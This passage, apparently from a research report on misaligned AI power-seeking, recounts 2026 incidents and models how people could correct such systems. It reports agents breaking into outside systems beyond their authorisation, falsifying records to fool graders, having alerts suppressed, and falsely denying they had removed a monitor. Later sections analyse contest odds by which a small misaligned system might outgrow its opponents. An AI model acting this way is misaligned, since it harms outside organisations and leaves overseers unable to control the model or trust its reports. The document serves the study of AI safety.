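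The agents' interest also faded when the access stopped looking useful. The agent that had sent out many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test programs, but it seems to have lost interest in the attack after other agents looked for a connection and found none.

OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to another model trained for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed.

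At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials meant to deceive the automated grader. The agents wrote about them openly in reasoning that people could read, unlike the patient system in Bostrom's treacherous turn. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the researchers cannot rule out that it misled them.

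### What ended the attack and what outlasted it

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Some of these detected that their access no longer worked and waited for it to come back.

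The keys and code left in OpenAI's software store were still available after the agents stopped. On July 19, agents in a separate test run, which used a different model, found and used them to regain administrator control of the store. They then took control of connected parts of OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI, they obtained login details for several internal services and used them to open connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal systems to the internet.

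A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 it stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The July 19 episode is the best evidence of compounding in any of these incidents, because agents that were no longer running had made it easier for later ones to gain access. The access had lasted about six days and allowed one further round of gains.

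Agents had already resumed messaging one another after an earlier clean-up. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the software store, and on June 26 agents gained administrator control of it. Heavy use crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased their messages. A new message board appeared two days later.

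OpenAI's explanation is that the research model had trained while the earlier message board existed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and during one training run the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common. Removing the agents' access therefore did not remove their tendency to seek it. This is also a feedback loop, but OpenAI's training process drove it, and there is no sign that any agent planned it.

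### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 had the longest chain of steps. The model was trying to publish malicious software in a public library of code. This required an account, and the account required an email address. The email provider required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried and failed to get money through online payment services and cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider, opened the account and published the software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and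 leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's database.

This model looked for money because its task seemed to require it next, not because it had any lasting interest in being rich. It stopped looking once it found a free alternative. An agent that acquires resources as steps towards one task will tend to gather only what the task needs, although a harder task might need a great deal.

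The other three incidents involved less escalation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, assuming it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it realised the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this last case in less depth.

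Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, but each run started from scratch, so the access gained in one did not help the next. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents could store what they found in a shared place.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. But its first, smaller search had missed one of the four cases, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

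The agents also did not reliably restrain themselves. The internal research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in its record. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Similar behaviour has appeared in tests by other organisations. According to OpenAI, models went beyond what testers had authorised in 19 cases during tests that the UK AI Security Institute began on July 25. Two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, which deliberately gave it internet access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

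### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the systems that monitor for misaligned behaviour (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

In one case, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from messages in a staff chat system, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitoring stalled, the agent decided that this rule did not apply to safety alerts. It then changed its mind and ordered a second agent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

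In the other case, an agent was copying part of an existing program and had an explicit instruction never to disable the monitor. It passed the job to a second agent but told it only to include monitoring "as appropriate". Both agents then took this looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the first agent falsely denied it.

Less monitoring makes an agent's other gains harder to reverse, even though it doesn't give the agent money or compute. In the earlier example of copies that pay for themselves, a lower shutdown rate was enough to turn a shrinking population into a growing one. An agent that made itself harder to notice could reduce its own losses in the same way.

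Neither agent is known to have used the reduced oversight for anything. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent started a new workload with monitoring turned off, so people were still watching the agent but not the workload. An unmonitored workload would be a useful step towards what METR calls a rogue deployment, though nothing suggests that the agents intended one. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. It is building tests for whether its models tend to evade this kind of monitoring or don't understand why it matters.

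### Whether these agents were rogue

The technology site Techdirt argued in September 2026 that these incidents resulted from faulty set-up and from models pursuing their tasks, and that "rogue" is the wrong word for them. Much of the evidence fits this. People chose the agents' tasks, some of which were impossible, and mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software from one of its products.

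Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic changed its assessment in September, after researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about the harm it might do.

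The OpenAI agents had even less excuse, since their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

The word "rogue" makes the two sides seem further apart than they are. As Techdirt's argument implies, the agents had no known ambitions of their own. But the Hugging Face attack was misaligned power-seeking, because the agents gained power in ways that humans did not intend. Better set-ups would have prevented most of the harm, but would not have changed how the models behaved once a set-up failed.

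### Whether any of the power lasted

AI agents have exceeded their instructions, cooperated without permission, broken into real companies and weakened their own monitoring. The published accounts contain no case of an agent keeping itself running after its developer shut it down, earning money and spending it on compute, or setting up copies of itself on outside machines. The replication tests described earlier show that models can do parts of this when researchers instruct them to.

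In the Hugging Face episode, the agents used the access they gained to get more access and more information about the test, but this didn't increase the resources they ran on. OpenAI supplied all their compute, and when it stopped the tests, nothing the agents had gained could replace that compute. In the terms of the earlier growth models, the agents had gains but no income, so only OpenAI could raise the limit on their power.

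The July 19 episode came closer to lasting power because later agents inherited what earlier ones had left. Like the copies that pay for themselves, the process would sustain itself only if each episode made more than one later episode possible on average. One inheritance followed by a clean-up is too little to estimate that average. The average might also be very different outside a company's test systems, where agents may have no shared store for leaving things to each other.

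The evidence of self-reinforcing power would be stronger if a group of agents kept some form of access for weeks while people tried to remove it, and used that access to gain more over several rounds. It would be stronger still if the agents used what they gained to get compute nobody had assigned them, or kept accumulating after their task was finished. The time between gains would also have to keep falling for reasons other than the developer launching more agents.

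Finding such evidence depends on companies looking for it. METR has asked them to log incidents systematically and to have the agents' motives investigated in the most serious cases, ideally by independent researchers. The incidents known so far come from agents that left a clear record of what they were doing. A system that hid its aims from people as carefully as some of these agents tried to hide their cheating from a grader might not appear in the logs.

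## Detection, correction and organised opposition

An AI system that gains power has to keep it while people try to take it back. Carlsmith points out that correction can be easy or very hard. A company that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be difficult to remove.

### Early failures as warning shots

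Carlsmith expects people to see misaligned systems misbehave while the systems are still weak. Weak systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. He calls these early failures warning shots. His examples include agents that lie, break out of test environments or get unauthorised access to resources. Agents did all of these things in 2026. Researchers can also deliberately provoke such failures in environments they control. He prefers warnings to come early, because the failures are easier to contain and people have longer to learn from them.

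A serious failure can also set off wider changes, which Carlsmith calls corrective feedback loops. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and a sufficiently frightening failure could lead to large-scale bans that would otherwise seem impossible. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the US, although Carlsmith thinks the reduction may have done more harm than good. In the earlier growth equations, a response that gets stronger as a system does more damage makes the system's losses rise faster than its size, which puts a ceiling on how large it can grow.

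### Why warnings may not be enough

People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may correct the behaviour they saw and leave its cause in place. For example, if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Similarly, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI erased the agents' messages, but a new message board appeared two days later.

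Warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice. Carlsmith worries that people would then conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence. There might not even be early warnings, since the understanding a system needs to see the value of power may be much the same as what it needs to see the consequences of getting caught.

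Some companies and governments may keep developing AI despite the warnings, because they think the risk is lower or are more willing to take it. If safer systems cost more or perform worse, cautious developers will fall behind, and so will people who use safe systems to defend against unsafe ones. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. He notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which might produce a stronger response.

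If people could not remove a misaligned system, or were unwilling to accept the losses that removing it would cause, they might have to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would be stable, since a system with long-term goals would still have reason to gain more power.

### How quickly people would have to respond

Whether people can correct an AI system that is gaining power depends on how fast they respond compared with how fast its power grows. If a response takes six months, power that doubles every month grows 64-fold before anyone acts, while power that doubles every year grows only 1.4-fold.

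The response also has to remove power faster than growth replaces it. Suppose that every six months people find and remove 90% of a system's power. A system that starts with 1 unit and doubles its power every month reaches 64 units before the first removal and falls to 6.4, then reaches about 410 before the second and falls to 41. A system that doubles every year falls to 0.14 after the first removal. At this rate of removal, a system loses power over time only if its doubling time is longer than about 1.8 months. If people removed 90% every month instead, even the system that doubles monthly would end each month with 80% less power than it had at the start.

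The starting size also matters. If 100 hidden copies grew 64-fold, there would be 6,400, which people might still be able to remove. At the same growth rate, a system that started with 2% of the world's compute would control all of it before the six months were over. Late action may also have less effect. In the RAND simulations, strong restrictions that began when the leader had a fivefold lead rarely stopped a leader whose technology gap was widening by itself.

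Response time includes the time needed to notice the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and that the company discovered this only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. The model had long since stopped running, but if it had been doubling its power every month, its power would have grown 128-fold over those seven months.

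Carlsmith notes that a company can quickly decide to recall a product, and emergency plans could save governments time. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to design such plans and how a warning shot leads to useful change.

### Contests between unequal sides

Economists use contest models to study how the resources each side commits to a struggle affect its chance of winning. In the best-known version, by Gordon Tullock, two sides commit resources A and B:

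chance that the first side wins = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. A side with twice its opponent's resources wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 94% if m is 4.

An advantage can also compound if the sides reinvest what they win. Suppose two sides fight over a new prize each round, divide it in proportion to their chances of winning, and commit their whole share to the next round. The ratio between their shares is then raised to the power m every round.

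| Round | Ratio if m = 0.5 | Ratio if m = 1 | Ratio if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.003 | 1.10 | 21 |

Decisiveness, m, therefore works like the returns exponent in the growth equations. A small lead becomes overwhelming if m is above 1, stays the same if m is 1 and disappears if m is below 1. A misaligned system that started with a tenth of its opponents' resources would have a 9% chance of winning a single contest if m were 1, but only a 1% chance if m were 2. The more decisive the contest, the more a small system would need to avoid an open fight.

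The model also shows when organised opposition matters. Suppose a system faces five opponents, each with the same resources as it has at the start, and takes the resources of every opponent it defeats. With an m of 2, it has a 50% chance of beating the first, 80% of beating the second and 90% of beating the third, and about a 33% chance of beating all five in turn. If the five united at the start, its chance would be less than 4%. With an m of 1, its chance is 17% whether or not they unite. Historically, coalitions formed against rising powers only about half the time. These results suggest that the absence of a coalition matters most when conflict is decisive.

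Nobody has measured m for a contest between humans and an AI system, and it might vary with the kind of contest. A struggle over who controls a data centre could be very decisive, because the winner gets everything inside it. A campaign to remove copies from millions of cheap devices might be much less decisive.

Resources can also be hard to compare. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) note that a side's effort in a contest can be the product of many inputs that it buys. If an AI system had half as much money as its opponents but got four times as much effort from each dollar, it would produce twice as much effort as they did.

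In 1989, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared Tullock's formula, which depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, with a family of models that depends on the difference between them. Under Tullock's formula, 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. In a difference model, the larger contest favours the stronger side much more, because the gap is 100 instead of 1. A side that commits nothing always loses to an active opponent under Tullock's formula, but keeps some chance of success in a difference model. If companies and governments fail to organise any defence, even a tiny system would therefore win under Tullock's formula, but it could still fail under a difference model.

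### Why the weaker side may fight harder

These calculations assume that each side commits everything it has, but both sides have other uses for their resources. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The richer side improves its relative position only if the contest is decisive enough. He used this to explain why political systems often redistribute income from rich to poor.

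In a simple model of this, two sides have 80 and 20 units of resources, and each divides them between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pot, which they split according to Tullock's formula. The poorer side puts all its resources into fighting at each level of decisiveness in the table, because a unit used for production adds little to the pot, while a unit used for fighting wins it more of what the richer side produces.

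| Decisiveness (m) | Share of its resources that the richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side's share of the pot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 45% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% |
| 4 | 38% | 15% |

The poorer side starts with 20% of the resources, so it gains ground when m is 1 or 2 and loses ground when m is 4.

The effect can be much larger for a very small contender. If m is 1 and a system has a millionth of all resources, it ends up with a thousandth of the pot, because the larger side loses so little that it has no reason to spend more than about 0.1% of its resources on defence. If the two sides repeated the contest with their new shares, the system would have about 3% after the second round, 18% after the third and half after the fifth.

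This is more a warning about neglect than a forecast. In the model, the sides compete for the whole world's output in every round, and the larger side never looks beyond the current one. People who expected the system to keep growing would spend far more at the start, when stopping it was cheap. The system's first gain would also be smaller in a more decisive contest, about 60-fold instead of 1,000-fold if m were 2. But companies and governments do often spend little on threats that have done them little harm so far. The paradox could also help humans later, since people who had already lost ground would have reason to fight harder.

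### AI systems as defenders

Carlsmith expects a misaligned system to face much better defences than those of 2021, when he wrote his report. Some defenders would be AI systems, including tools without goals and agents that behave well at least in that role. A system that outperforms the best individual human may therefore still be weaker than large organisations that use AI.

Companies already use AI systems to look for misbehaviour by other AI systems. In Anthropic's search for further break-ins, simple checks for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records. Claude then reviewed these records, which were too many for any human team to read. But Claude was checking other Claude models, which might share its flaws. This kind of defence could fail suddenly if too many of the monitors were misaligned, as happens in Mohseni's model, where monitors are drawn from the population they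 watch.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore do 20% more of the same work on the same chips. This is the kind of competitive disadvantage that Carlsmith worries about, though it might be small compared with the harm from another serious incident.

Misaligned systems might also oppose each other. Two systems with different goals compete for the same resources, and either might do better by helping humans stop the other. Carlsmith also considers whether systems with fairly different goals might coordinate against humans.

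Their choice would depend on what each side could offer. Suppose a rogue system has 10% of all resources, human defenders and reliable AI systems have 80%, and a second misaligned system has 10%. If m is 2 and the two misaligned systems ally, they have about a 6% chance of winning. Splitting the winnings equally would give the second system an expected 3% of all resources, so humans could win its help by promising slightly more than that. If the second system had 30% and the defenders only 60%, the alliance would have a 31% chance of winning. The second system could claim three quarters of the winnings, and humans would have to promise it more than 23% of all resources. Humans would therefore have to promise more as misaligned systems came to hold more resources, and the systems would have to believe that humans would keep their promises.

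Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI systems will cooperate with each other. Two OpenAI models worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, but they came from the same company and had similar tasks. In the vending competition, models from different companies tried to fix prices, but one soon undercut the agreed price.

### How quickly people responded in 2026

The incidents of July 2026 tested whether warning shots lead to correction. The table gives the number of days from July 13, when Hugging Face locked out the agents, to each item. Its third column shows how much a system's power would have grown by then if it had doubled every month. The agents' own power did not grow this way, and not every item was a direct reaction to the attack.

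| Response | Date | Growth if power doubled monthly | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped the tests | July 20 (7 days) | 1.2-fold | Ended the agents' access |
| OpenAI slowed its training | August 18 (36 days) | 2.3-fold | Delayed some training and expanded monitoring |
| The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents | October 14 (93 days) | 8-fold | Put legal pressure on companies to disclose incidents |
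| METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report | October 20 (99 days) | 10-fold | Gave the public an outside judgement |
| Countries and companies signed the Paris Call | November 9 (119 days) | 15-fold | Added voluntary promises |
| California sued OpenAI | November 16 (126 days) | 18-fold | Began a court case |

OpenAI could act first because it controlled the machines. Even so, the seven-day delay was long enough for a second group of agents to use the keys the first had left behind. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

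### What the developers changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. By August 18 it had resumed some of this work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. It also set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity.

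These are real changes to how OpenAI develops AI, made within about five weeks, but they did not end the problem. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary programming work had weakened its monitoring, the defence it had just expanded.

After Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 test runs with internet access, the UK AI Security Institute stopped allowing such access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

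Cotra (2026), one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also slowed some of its training after the incidents. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for outsiders to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies would therefore need to publish far more evidence before anyone could write useful standards or check that companies were following them.

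Critics of Anthropic see signs that the pressure for caution has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts complaints that the company had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control, and had proposed a federal bill that would override parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, could have handled the bill better, and had made costly choices for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Both sides' examples fit Carlsmith's prediction that competition would weaken correction without preventing it.

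### What outside institutions changed

California's attorney general began investigating after the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). In its lawsuit, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety, and asks for penalties and a court order to change the company's practices. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

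The investigation has already produced some information. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 19 cases it had published by mid-October. It also accuses the company of resisting subpoenas and handing over little beyond public material. These are allegations, and the suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

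*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) first reported the FTC's inquiry on September 30. The agency sent its demands two weeks later. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The inquiry concerns consumer protection, so it may reveal whether the companies misled customers without establishing whether their models are safe.

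Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that they had promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but had set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Warnings between companies could speed up detection of a spreading system, but the agreement gives nobody the power to stop one.

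### Outside review of the developers

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main protection is the models' limited abilities, and it will weaken as models improve.

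Their review was fairly light. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication or removed any part, though it did neither. In September Amodei had committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to its employees'. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An evaluator in that position can warn the public but can't force the company to stop.

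METR published the results of a closer investigation on November 5. It thought catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that these models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Such secrecy slows the spread of technology to rivals, but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how close a feedback loop in AI research might be.

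The slowdowns after the July incidents did not reverse the broader trend. Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), even though Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. At that rate, the four months California took to sue would cover eight months of progress at the earlier pace.
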